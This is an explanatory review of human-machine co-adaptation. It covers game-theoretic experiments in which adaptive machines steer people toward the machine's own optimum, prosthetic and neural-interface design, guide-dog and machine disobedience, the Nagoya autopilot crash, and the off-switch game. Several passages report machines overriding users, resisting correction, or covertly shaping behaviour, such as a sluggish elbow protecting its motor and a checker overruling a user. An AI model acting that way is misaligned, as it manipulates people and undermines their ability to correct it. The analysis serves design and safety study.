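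Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a small game in which these equilibria lie at different points. The person chooses a number *h* by moving a cursor sideways, and the machine chooses a number *m*. Their costs are

*c*_H = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

for the human and

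*c*_M = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

for the machine. The human's ideal outcome is *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, where *c*_H is zero. The machine's is *h* = 0 and *m* = 0. Neither player can bring about its ideal alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers.

To find the Nash equilibrium, we first find the *h* that minimizes the human's cost *c*_H for a fixed *m*. Setting the slope of *c*_H with respect to *h* to zero gives *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. Doing the same for the machine gives *m* = *h*. Both equations hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, where the human's cost is 0.144.

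Now let the machine respond at once, so that *m* = *h* at every moment. Whatever the human chooses, the machine's number comes along with it, and the human's cost becomes

0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096.

This cost is smallest at *h* = 0.2, where it is 0.08. The human is in effect the leader of a Stackelberg game and does much better than at the Nash point.

A machine that can choose its rule has another option. If it plays *m* = *Lh* for some slope *L*, the human's cost is

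(½ − *L*/3 + 7*L*²/30)*h*² + ((10 − 22*L*)/75)*h* + 0.096.

With *L* = 5/11 the middle term disappears, and the human's best choice is *h* = 0. Then *m* is also 0, which is the machine's optimum. If the machine instead committed to a fixed action, its best choice would be −0.08. The human would respond with −0.16, and the machine's cost would be 0.016 instead of zero.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
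| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads by its choice of rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Human's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The human's cost is 0.016 higher when being steered than when leading, but still much lower than at the Nash point. Several of these outcomes are also wasteful. At *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, for example, the human's cost would be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010, both lower than when the human leads. They don't stay there, because a machine minimizing its own cost responds to *h* = 0.1 by moving to *m* = 0.1.

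### A fast machine follows

Chasnov and colleagues then had people play the game in three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. A bar on the screen showed participants their current cost, which they were told to keep as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action. The software reversed left and right at random between trials so that people could not memorize a good position.

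In one experiment the machine kept taking small steps that lowered its own cost. With these cost functions, each step is

new *m* = (1 − *α*) × old *m* + *α* × *h*,

where *α* is the adaptation rate, and the machine took 60 steps a second. At *α* = 1 it copied the human immediately. At *α* = 0 it did not adapt at all and stayed at −0.2. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order.

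At the slowest rate, people's typical actions did not differ significantly from the Nash point. At the fastest rate, they did not differ significantly from the point where the human leads, and the human's cost was lower. The slowest-rate result is less interesting because the machine was fixed at −0.2, which only tests whether people can find their best response to a constant.

The machine's response time explains the shift. With *α* = 0.003, the machine needs nearly four seconds to cover half the distance to the human's position, so someone who moves the cursor and looks at the bar sees mostly the effect of their own movement. With *α* = 0.1, it covers half the distance in about a tenth of a second, so the bar already reflects the machine's response. People can then find the leader's best action by trial and error, without knowing that they are the leader.

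A patient person could lead a slow machine too, by holding the cursor still until the machine caught up. One participant may have noticed this, remarking that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still". Whether the person can lead therefore depends on how long the machine takes to respond compared with how long the person is willing to wait.

### When modelling the partner backfires

In another experiment the machine tried to learn how the person responded to it. It worked with pairs of 20-second trials:

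1. In one trial it played *m* = *Lh*, starting with *L* = 1.
2. In the other it played the same rule plus a small constant.
3. It divided the change in the person's typical action by the change in its own. This gave an estimate of how far the person moves when the machine moves by one unit.
4. It calculated the best slope *L* for itself, assuming that the person would go on responding in that way, and began again with the new slope.

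In theory, the person facing *m* = *h* moves down 0.2 units for each unit the machine moves up. The machine's best slope is then 1.17. In later rounds it rises to 1.26, then 1.30, and approaches 1.35, with the gap roughly halving each round.

After ten rounds, the slopes of both players' rules were close to the predicted equilibrium of consistent conjectures. Their actions had moved toward it but stopped significantly short. The published statistics imply an average final *h* of about 0.25, while the predicted value was 0.276. The change helped the human and hurt the machine, as predicted in the table, where the machine's cost more than doubles from 0.020 to 0.043.

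The machine lost by learning about its partner, even though its estimates were accurate, because it treated the person's way of responding as fixed. That way of responding was partly a reaction to the machine's own rule. Each time the machine changed its slope, the person's response changed too, so the machine always optimized against a response that was about to change.

### Steering people by changing the rule

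The remaining experiment gave the machine a simpler method that avoids this error. The machine again ran pairs of 20-second trials, now with two slightly different slopes, and compared its typical cost in each. It then adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered its cost. This is a *policy gradient* method, because the machine lowers its cost by changing its policy. The machine has no model of the person, but it waits for the person to adapt before measuring its cost, so each measurement includes the person's reaction to the policy.

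Each rule *m* = *Lh* is a straight line through the machine's ideal point. The person can reach only the outcomes on that line, and changing *L* changes its slope. The machine keeps adjusting *L* until the person's best point on the line is the machine's ideal point.

Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the point where they lead almost to the machine's ideal. The published statistics imply an average final *h* of about 0.04, four-fifths of the way from 0.2 to 0. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference from the target (*P* = 0.07). However, their test statistic and *P* value are more consistent with about nine data points than with 20, and with 20 the remaining gap would be borderline significant. The final slope did differ significantly from 5/11.

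Repetitions make the main result more convincing. In one, 20 people began with a machine that stayed at zero, and from the fifth round on, the range of the middle half of their actions included the machine's ideal. In another, with 18 people, the machine steered people towards each of the nine ideal points the researchers gave it. The method also worked with cost functions of a different mathematical form.

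The people in this experiment found nearly the best action available to them in each trial, which is why the machine could steer them so reliably.

### Who leads

The three experiments are easier to understand if one compares how quickly each thing changes, because a partner leads by changing slowly enough to take the other's full reaction into account. In the steering experiment, the machine's action followed the cursor within a sixtieth of a second, the person settled on an action within 20 seconds, and the machine's rule changed only every 40 seconds. The person therefore led the machine's actions but was led by its rule.

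Who leads in the game-theoretic sense depends on how the arm responds and adapts, not on who is called the director. The wearer leads if the arm responds instantly by a fixed rule, even if it follows its own cost function. But the wearer may be following if the arm revises that rule every evening based on how its motors performed that day.

When the elbow's motor heats up while the wearer holds a full cup, the elbow could lower the arm, but the wearer would notice and resent this. It could instead become slightly sluggish whenever the motor is warm. The wearer would probably learn to put cups down sooner, because that is the best way to use a sluggish elbow. The motor would stay cool, and the arm would still carry out every command. An elbow that learned by policy gradient could develop this behaviour without anyone designing it, if motor temperature were part of its cost function.

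A person who knew that the machine was testing slopes could fight back by deliberately responding badly to the ones they disliked. The machine could in turn learn to allow for this, and Chasnov and colleagues note that in theory such reasoning can go on forever. They did not observe it, and suggest that neither their participants nor their machines had the computing resources for it. Their participants also had only 10 to 14 minutes and a bar to look at, whereas someone who wears an arm has months with it. The researchers conclude that misaligned machines may need limits on the algorithms they can use.

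### A map that goes out of date

In the first of these experiments, people learned only the cost of their current action. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more information would change the outcome. It used a similar game, with one or two numbers for each player, and five adaptation rates. Thirty people played each version.

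The earlier result held when the display was a circle that showed only the current cost. As the machine's adaptation rate rose, play moved from near the Nash point to near the point where the human leads, and the human's cost fell. The machine's own cost was lowest, close to zero, at an intermediate rate, because its ideal point in this game lies halfway between the two equilibria and play passes near it. A designer who tuned the adaptation rate for the machine's benefit could therefore steer people without changing the algorithm.

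Another 30 people saw shaded dots around the cursor. The dots showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. At every rate, play tended to shift back towards the Nash point, and at the middle rate people's costs went up.

In the game worked out above, an accurate map can mislead the person because it leaves out the machine's response. Suppose the machine copies the person and both are at 0.2, so the person's cost is 0.080. The map correctly shows that the cost would be 0.051 at *h* = 0.05 if *m* stayed at 0.2. But when the person moves there, the machine follows, and the cost rises to 0.089.

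Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the map when they could not anticipate the machine, but they did not record where people looked, so this is a guess. For an adaptive arm, the result supports showing the wearer what will happen after the arm has responded. A display of the arm's present state may be easier to build but could make the wearer a worse leader.

### Finding the human's optimum

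The machines discussed so far minimize their own cost functions. A machine designed to serve the person has a different problem, because it isn't given the person's cost function.

One approach is to infer from behaviour the cost function that would explain it. *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) applies game theory to people and robots in physical contact and, according to Chasnov and colleagues, takes this approach. Inferring a cost function is an *inverse problem*, and such problems often have many solutions, as with the wearer who carries cups slowly. If the robot picks the wrong explanation, it will help in the wrong way.

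Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, found a way to avoid the inverse problem. Their machine wants the same thing as the human but has no information about the cost. It only observes what the human does. For one number each, it keeps a guess (*ĥ*, *m̂*) at the human's ideal outcome and repeats three steps:

1. It holds its own action at *m̂* and waits for the human to settle on the best *h*.
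2. It plays the rule *m* = *m̂* + (*h* − *ĥ*), which moves its action one unit for each unit that the human moves, and waits again.
3. It takes the human's action from step 1 as the new *ĥ*, and its own final action from step 2 as the new *m̂*.

In the experiments the human's cost was ½*h*² + ½*m*², so the human's ideal was (0, 0). Suppose the machine starts with the guess (0.4, 0.5). In step 1 it holds *m* at 0.5, and the human settles on *h* = 0. In step 2 it follows the rule *m* = *h* + 0.1, and the human does best with *h* = −0.05, which makes *m* equal to 0.05. The new guess is (0, 0.05), the next is (0, 0.025), and the error keeps halving each round.

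The method works because each of its two steps lets the person choose among outcomes along a different line through the machine's guess. If the person has no reason to move away from the guess along either line, their cost must be flat in both directions there. A bowl-shaped cost is flat in two directions only at the bottom, so the guess must be the person's ideal. In the steering experiment, the machine also varied its rule and observed the person's reactions, but it used them to reach its own ideal rather than to find the person's.

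Eighty people played the version with one number each, ten from each of eight starting guesses. The machine's guess quickly approached the human's ideal from all eight starting points, closely matching the simulations. Twenty people played each of three larger versions, in which one or both players controlled two numbers, and the guesses converged in those as well. People who failed an attention check five times could not continue, so everyone in the sample was at least able to do the task.

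Each round needs more trials when the person or the machine controls more numbers, because the machine has to test each combination of a human input and a machine output separately. With two numbers each, a round took five trials of 25 seconds, and ten rounds took about 21 minutes. An arm with two muscle signals and three joints would need seven trials a round, or about half an hour for ten rounds at the same pace. The wearer's preferences would have to stay the same throughout, while the arm behaved in unfamiliar ways.

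Isa and colleagues regard the prescribed cost as a key limitation of their work. The experimenters chose people's goal for them and displayed it as a circle, so they could check whether the algorithm had found it. Outside the laboratory, people have their own goals, and there is usually no measurement to check the machine's result against. The researchers suggest starting with assisted walking, where people tend to minimize the energy they use, which a breathing mask can measure.

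### Cursors moved by muscle

People who steer an interface with muscle signals have goals that no experimenter assigned, such as limiting their effort. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) proposed using game theory to design interfaces of this kind. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues then tested the approach with 14 people in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

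Each participant wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. A *decoder*, the software that converts muscle signals into cursor speed, kept adapting while the person learned to use it. Its output varied continuously, unlike that of pattern recognition, which picks one movement from a list.

In the game that Madduri and colleagues used as a model, the person and the decoder are each penalized for tracking error and for their own effort. A version with one muscle signal shows why the effort penalties matter. In this version, the person's muscle output is *E* times the distance to the target, and the cursor's speed is *D* times the muscle output, so tracking is ideal when *DE* = 1. The person minimizes (1 − *DE*)² + *aE*², and the decoder minimizes (1 − *DE*)² + *bD*². At the Nash equilibrium with active control, the effort penalties *aE*² and *bD*²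 are equal, and *DE* falls short of 1 by the square root of *ab*.

| Penalty on the person, *a* | Penalty on the decoder, *b* | Person's gain, *E* | Decoder's gain, *D* | Tracking, *DE* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.98 |

When the penalty on the decoder's gain is quadrupled, the decoder does less, the person compensates by raising their own gain by about 40 per cent, and tracking hardly changes.

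*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the article, reports this kind of effect in the experiment. The penalty on the decoder's effort influenced the users' effort but not their performance. The decoder's learning rate affected performance, but its starting point did not.

A designer could raise or lower the effort penalty. A decoder that does more would help someone with a tired arm. In rehabilitation, one designed to do less could counter the slacking that Wolbrecht and colleagues found. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Burden on using this second approach to draw out muscle activity that would be hard to ask for. But the patient would then be working harder because of a software setting, without having explicitly agreed to it. Gillam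 also reports that Meta Reality Labs helped to fund the research and that Orsborn is one of its scientific advisers. Meta has an interest in the results because it makes a wristband that reads muscle signals.

### What the data can show about the user

Madduri and colleagues could not observe the user's policy directly, so they estimated it. They divided each session into windows and, for each one, fitted the linear rule that best related muscle activity to the cursor and target. They took changes in the fitted rule from one window to the next as evidence that the user had adapted.

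*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) objects that different users can produce the same fitted rules. The decoder affects where the cursor goes, and therefore which situations the user responds to. A change in the fitted rule could come from new situations rather than a new way of responding.

Suppose a user contracts a muscle by one unit for each centimetre of error, up to a maximum of five units. With a poor decoder, the errors are typically 10 centimetres to either side, so the user responds with five units and the fitted rule is 0.5 units per centimetre. With a better decoder, the errors shrink to 4 centimetres and the fitted rule is 1 unit per centimetre. The user seems to have become twice as responsive, but would still respond to any given error as before.

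Waggoner's proof compares a user who follows a constant rule with one whose rule varies in ways that cancel out within each window. The fitted rules are identical for both users, so a researcher cannot tell from the data whether a user adapts.

The objection applies to some users more than others. If someone follows a single straight-line rule throughout a window, and the errors in that window vary in every direction, the fit recovers the rule apart from noise. The fit can be wrong when the rule is curved, when it changes within the window, or when the errors lie mostly along one line. Muscles have a maximum output and people adjust from moment to moment, so the first two conditions are hard to rule out.

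Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected the behaviour of user and decoder together. It is still unclear how much of the change took place in the user, and which cost function the user was following. This may not matter to a designer who only wants good tracking, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes that training with the interface will leave a patient with stronger or better-coordinated muscles after the session.

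Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder to show how the user responds to situations that the user's own behaviour did not cause. Chasnov's and Isa's machines also varied their rules, but the variations were planned rather than random. Longer sessions in which the decoder starts afresh less often would help to separate passing adjustments from lasting ones. Random changes are harmless on a screen, but in a worn arm they would have to be small enough not to cause accidents such as spilling coffee.

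### When both correct the same error

Co-adaptation can also fail to settle. Suppose a cup tilts 10 degrees to the left, and the wearer and the automatic wrist each correct the full 10 degrees at the same time. The cup now tilts 10 degrees to the right. Both correct again, and it tips back. If the wearer corrects a fraction *p* of each error and the wrist a fraction *q*, the error after each attempt is

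(1 − *p* − *q*) × the previous error.

With *p* = *q* = 0.5, the cup is level after one attempt. With 0.8 each, it swings from side to side, but the swings die out. With 1.2 each, every swing is 40 per cent larger than the last. If only one partner adapted, the same value of 1.2 would shrink the error to a fifth with each attempt. Testing an adaptive wrist on a bench, or with a wearer who has stopped learning, would therefore not reveal the problem.

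What the partners learn can also fail to settle. The algorithm of Isa, Ratliff and Burden settles quickly when the human's cost is ½*h*² + ½*m*². If the cost were ½*h*² − 1.5*hm* + 1.25*m*², which is also bowl-shaped with its lowest point at zero, a machine starting with *ĥ* = 0 and *m̂* = 1 would revise *m̂* to −1, then 2.5, then −4. The guesses would settle if the machine moved *m̂* only a fifth of the way to each new value, but it would learn more slowly. Isa and colleagues leave general conditions for convergence to future work.

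In the muscle experiment, Madduri found that the decoder's learning rate could disrupt co-adaptation, but the range of safe rates may be fairly wide. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated users who learned at different speeds and found that a broad range of interface learning rates gave close to the best efficiency for a given user. The simulated users also reached a stable equilibrium sooner and controlled the interface more efficiently with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one.

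If adaptation by the machine carries these risks, a designer might prefer to choose one good decoder and let the person learn it. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show mathematically that, under their model's assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user.

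This is compatible with De Santis's simulations, which compared co-adaptation with what the same user would otherwise have attained, not with an ideal decoder chosen in advance. So the argument for an adaptive assistant depends on how hard that ideal decoder is to find and how long it stays ideal. It may not stay ideal for long on an arm whose electrodes shift and whose wearer's muscles change. An assistant could then adapt just enough to keep up with those changes, and otherwise stay fixed while its director learns.

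## Disagreement, override and the user's sense of control

Even an assistant that has learned well will sometimes favour one movement while its director commands another, and one of them has to prevail. Pilarski and colleagues expected the director's instructions to be able to override the assistant's own goals. But they also mentioned guide dogs, which are trained to refuse some of their owners' orders.

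### The dog that refuses an order

A blind person and a guide dog divide the work of crossing a street. According to The Seeing Eye (2024), an American guide dog school, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward". The dog then walks straight from curb to curb and avoids any car that enters the crossing, such as one turning right on a red light. If a car is already coming when the handler gives the command, the dog should stay where it is, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*.

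Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* describes how trainers teach dogs to refuse an unsafe command. The dog first learns to walk forward reliably on command for a treat. The trainer then gives the same command in front of a barrier or a ditch, but rewards the dog before it takes a step. The trainer touches the obstacle so that the dog connects it with standing still, and encourages the dog to find a way around. Narrow passages and traffic come later. Decades ago, trainers taught this by walking dogs into moving cars, and many dogs dropped out. Trainers report that dogs that have learned to refuse go forward just as readily when the way is clear.

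A guide dog doesn't want to be hit by a car, so its own interest probably helps protect its handler in traffic. A low branch is harder, because the dog can walk under it and has to judge whether the handler can. Similarly, a prosthetic arm's goal of protecting its motor sometimes coincides with the wearer's goal, but at other times the arm has to act on a goal that is only the wearer's.

The handler also needs training. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) tells handlers to expect a refusal at any crossing, stay calm, reward the dog and keep facing the right way. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* explains that one dog may back up from a car while another speeds up to get past it, so handlers spend part of the class learning their own dog's responses.

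Pilot Dogs recommends practicing refusals, preferably once on every walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side, and says "forward" just before it passes. The dog should disobey, and the handler praises it for doing so. If the dog starts to hesitate at every curb, the handler stops the exercise for a few days.

Handlers can also destroy the skill. If they habitually step into the road as they give the command, or push the dog forward with the harness, the dog learns that they want instant obedience and that checking for cars is no longer its job. Suppose a handler misjudges one crossing in 100 and the dog misses one in ten of those mistakes. The pair then steps out in front of a car once in 1,000 crossings. If the dog has stopped checking, this rises to once in 100. Pilot Dogs warns that nobody can guarantee a correct response from the dog, so the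 handler must keep judging the traffic as if alone.

### Disobedient machines

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines working with people should have a similar ability. Briggs and Scheutz had earlier enabled a robot to evaluate a single order and explain a refusal. Mirsky wants the machine to also consider the plan behind the order. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and propose another route before they reach it.

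The model has five steps, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone. They would apply as follows to a prosthetic hand that is holding hot coffee over the wearer's lap when it receives a command to open:

1. *Global objectives.* The assistant has standing goals, such as keeping the wearer safe.
2. *Local objectives.* It infers what the wearer wants now, which is probably to put the cup down.
3. *Plan recognition.* It infers how the wearer means to do this. They may think the cup is already over the table.
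4. *Consistency check.* It compares the plan with both kinds of objective and finds that opening the hand would serve neither.
5. *Mediation.* It proposes something else, asks, or overrides the command. The hand could stay closed, vibrate, and open if the wearer repeats the command.

Mirsky recommends starting with machines whose objectives completely match their users' and whose freedom to act has clear limits. An arm with a goal of its own does not meet the first condition. It might refuse to lift a cup because its motor is warm, and the wearer would have trouble telling whether it had refused for that reason or for their safety.

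One of Mirsky's examples shows how easily a machine can go too far. On the proposed scale of autonomy, a grammar checker is at a level where the user decides whether to accept a correction. But the example of justified disobedience at that level is a checker that overrules the user, correcting a legal document after they have dismissed the suggestion.

A guide dog at the curb mostly has a veto, since the pair crosses only if both dog and handler go. A mutual veto works well when doing nothing is safe, but with a prosthesis it often isn't. A prosthetic hand that keeps gripping a hot pan when its wearer tries to let go can injure the wearer, so the wearer needs a way to override it.

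### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew and the autopilot had been moving different parts of the tail in opposite directions.

The tail of an A300 has a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with a hinged flap called the elevator along its rear edge. The control column moves the elevator. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, which is slower but more powerful.

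In an August letter, the NTSB (1994), the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,070 feet when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed the mistake, but the mode stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which in this mode commanded a climb, while the first officer pushed the column forward to descend.

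Over 18 seconds the stabilizer moved from about 5 degrees to its limit of nearly 13 degrees nose-up, while the elevator pointed nose-down. The two roughly cancelled, so the aircraft continued to descend and came close to its normal path. The crew therefore saw a fairly ordinary approach, although the column was unusually hard to push.

According to the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the balance ended when an automatic protection against stalling increased engine thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around. Even with the elevator fully down, the crew could not stop the nose from rising to 52 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 78 knots, stalled at about 1,800 feet and fell.

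Above 1,500 feet, a force of about 33 pounds on the column would disconnect the autopilot, so the first officer's push might have been enough there. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force would disconnect it, and pushing against the autopilot made the stabilizer move further the other way. The switches that pilots normally used to adjust the stabilizer had no effect in these modes. A warning sounded when a pilot moved the stabilizer by hand, but the autopilot moved it almost silently. The aircraft also had no warning light for the conflict.

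The Japanese investigators listed twelve factors. Several concern the crew, who kept pushing, coordinated poorly and did not understand the override function well enough. Others concern the design of the lever, the missing warning and an unclear manual. The last two concern a software modification that Airbus had offered ten months before the crash, which would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in these modes above 400 feet by applying force to the column. Airbus had only recommended it, the authority responsible for the design had not promptly made it compulsory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it.

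The crew had engaged the autopilot well above 400 feet. The NTSB concluded that the crash would probably not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot, or if something had alerted the crew to the moving stabilizer. It also described a 1991 incident near Moscow in which the crew of an Airbus A310 unknowingly resisted the autopilot, and the plane pitched up violently three times before they regained control.

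### What changed after the crash

China Airlines installed the software by September 1994. The French authority gave operators 24 months to install it, and the US authority gave them 60 days. The NTSB wanted further changes because the autopilot could still resist a pilot below 400 feet. It pointed out that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had disconnection systems and warnings that worked at any height.

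The Japanese commission asked for a disconnection function that would work at any height and in any phase of flight, protection against a prolonged conflict between the stabilizer and elevator, and a direct warning. It also doubted that training alone could solve the problem, since pilots rarely use these functions and think less clearly in an emergency.

The crash was the main reason for a wider US study of how crews work with automation. According to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), pilots told the study team that they often wondered why the automation had done something, what it was doing now and what it would do next. The resulting rule took effect in 2006. *Flight guidance system*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires each pilot to have a control on the wheel that quickly disengages the autopilot. The autopilot must also not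 create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it.

At a curb, the pair stops if either partner refuses to go. At Nagoya, the crew could have disconnected the autopilot, but they pushed the column against it, which only added to the conflict.

### The value of being stopped

The Nagoya autopilot was not designed to treat the first officer's push as information about what he wanted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to treat a person's intervention that way. As in the assistance game, the robot serves a person but has incomplete information about their values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off.

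Suppose an action is worth +2 to the director with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The assistant can't tell which value applies, but the director can.

| What the assistant does | Contribution if the action is good | Contribution if it is bad | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
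| Defers to a director who never errs | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Defers to a director who errs a tenth of the time | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.1 × (−1.2) = −0.12 | 0.96 |

The assistant does best to defer because the director blocks most bad actions and allows most good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the director never errs, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

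The advantage of deferring can disappear when the director makes mistakes and the assistant is confident. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 1.75, while deferring to a director who errs a tenth of the time is worth about 1.70. With these values, the assistant does better to ignore the director once its confidence passes about 93 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

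They add that the toddler argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. This matters for a prosthesis, because software that misreads muscle commands can make a wearer with perfect judgement look like a director who errs. An assistant that cannot tell a noisy signal from a bad decision would defer least to the people with the weakest signals. These people need a clearer way to say no, such as a separate button.

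Deferring also takes the director's time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns that a robot that is too uncertain will ask too often to be useful. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.2 and the director never errs, asking before an action of this kind is worthwhile only when the chance that it is bad exceeds 0.2/3, or about 7 per cent.

Switching off is also harder than the argument implies, because an arm holding a full cup can't just go limp. If switching off lowers the director's payoff by 1, the value of deferring to a director who never errs falls from 1.2 to 0.8. A designer can recover much of that loss by making "off" mean that the arm holds its position.

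### No time to ask

A cup that slips from a hand one metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds, which is less than the 0.66 seconds that people in Mathewson and Pilarski's 2017 study needed to react. An assistant that needed the user's approval before tightening the grip would receive it only after the cup had hit the floor.

When a person and a machine are tightly coupled, they therefore have to settle some questions of authority in advance. The wearer could give the hand standing permission to tighten when a sensor detects slipping. The wearer still decides, but about a kind of situation instead of a single movement. Tightening is a good candidate because the assistant can detect the need quickly and the wearer can loosen the grip after a false alarm. Opening the hand is a poor candidate because a mistake could drop a cup, which the wearer can't undo.

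Permission of this kind needs limits. A grip that saves a ceramic mug may crush a paper cup, so the wearer might allow only a limited amount of extra force. The wearer also needs to know when the permission applies. Airbus had also settled authority in advance, with a rule that changed at 1,500 feet, but the crew at Nagoya did not understand it well enough.

The assistant should not be able to extend its own permission, because a machine can steer a person by gradually changing its rule, as Chasnov and colleagues showed. A hand that learns to grip earlier may be useful, but the wearer should approve the change before it takes effect.

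### Measuring the feeling of control

*Sense of agency* is a person's feeling that they are causing an action. It differs from agency on the Alberta scale, because a wearer can have ambitious goals and still feel that the arm moves by itself.

A common explanation is the *comparator model*, in which people predict the result of an action and feel less in control when the actual result differs noticeably from the prediction.

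Researchers usually measure sense of agency with a questionnaire, which records people's judgement after the event. A less direct method uses *intentional binding*. Participants perform an action, such as pressing a key, and estimate how long the result took to appear. They tend to give shorter estimates when they caused the result themselves.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) proposed a measure that a robot could calculate during use, the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the robot moves. If the person and the assistant give equally strong commands 60 degrees apart, this angle is 14 degrees when the assistant has a quarter of the control, 30 degrees when it has half, and 46 degrees when it has three quarters. If both command the same direction, the angle is zero whatever the assistant's share.

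### More help, less felt control

Collier and colleagues tested 24 people with a joystick and a robot arm. Each person repeatedly moved the gripper towards a small can, with the robot's share of control set at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in a random order. The robot's share affected only the direction of movement. The person still set the speed, and the arm stopped when they released the joystick. After each setting, the person rated four statements, including one about whether the arm had seemed to obey their will.

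Agreement fell on all four measures as the robot's share rose, with the clearest differences in the middle of the range. People also felt more in control on trials in which the gripper took a longer path (*r* = 0.52), which suggests a trade-off between efficiency and felt control. This correlation doesn't show that a longer path makes people feel more in control, because the robot's share affected both. The calculation also treats 120 ratings from 24 people as independent. Some trials with a lot of assistance had both a nearly ideal path and a rating above neutral.

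In the second part of the experiment, participants could set the robot's share themselves with a dial. It started at 50 per cent, and the average stayed at or near that value in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials. People chose nearly full assistance in about a fifth of the trials and no assistance in 4.7 per cent. They made a noticeable change in only 15.6 per cent. Collier and colleagues suspect that the dial took too much attention and that the starting value influenced people's choices. These results are therefore weak evidence that people want to share control equally.

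Earlier studies found that people sometimes give up performance to keep control. Collier and colleagues describe one by Gopinath, Jain and Argall in which users adjusted the arbitration rule themselves. The users chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did.

The same pattern appears among people who might use such robots every day. In a three-week study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries operated a robot arm either manually or with full automation. Automation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied robots that feed people with mobility impairments and found that participants tended to prefer the methods that took more effort but left them more control. Participants with milder limitations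 seemed to expect more of the robot, so one default is unlikely to suit everybody.

People may dislike automation because they want control or because the automation makes mistakes. A Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine, can help separate these reasons. Viswanathan and colleagues used this approach with a powered wheelchair in 2014.

### Help that feels like one's own action

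Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which assistance could improve or preserve the user's sense of control. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), people knew they were being assisted but still credited themselves with the resulting improvement. In another, by Wen and colleagues (2021), help with slowing down eased the conflict between driving performance and sense of agency.

The comparator model is consistent with both kinds of result. A driver who wants to stop at a line and stops there gets the predicted outcome, even if software did some of the braking. Someone who pushes a joystick left and sees the arm move forward gets an outcome they didn't predict, even if forward is the shorter way to the can. The robot in Collier's experiment always moved straight to its target, so any detour the person wanted produced a mismatch.

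Liang and colleagues found that operators' sense of agency was comparable with and without the software's help, even though the software sometimes took over one of the two robot arms completely. This may be because the software stepped in when operators were already struggling, and help may feel less intrusive then, but the experiment was not designed to test that explanation alone.

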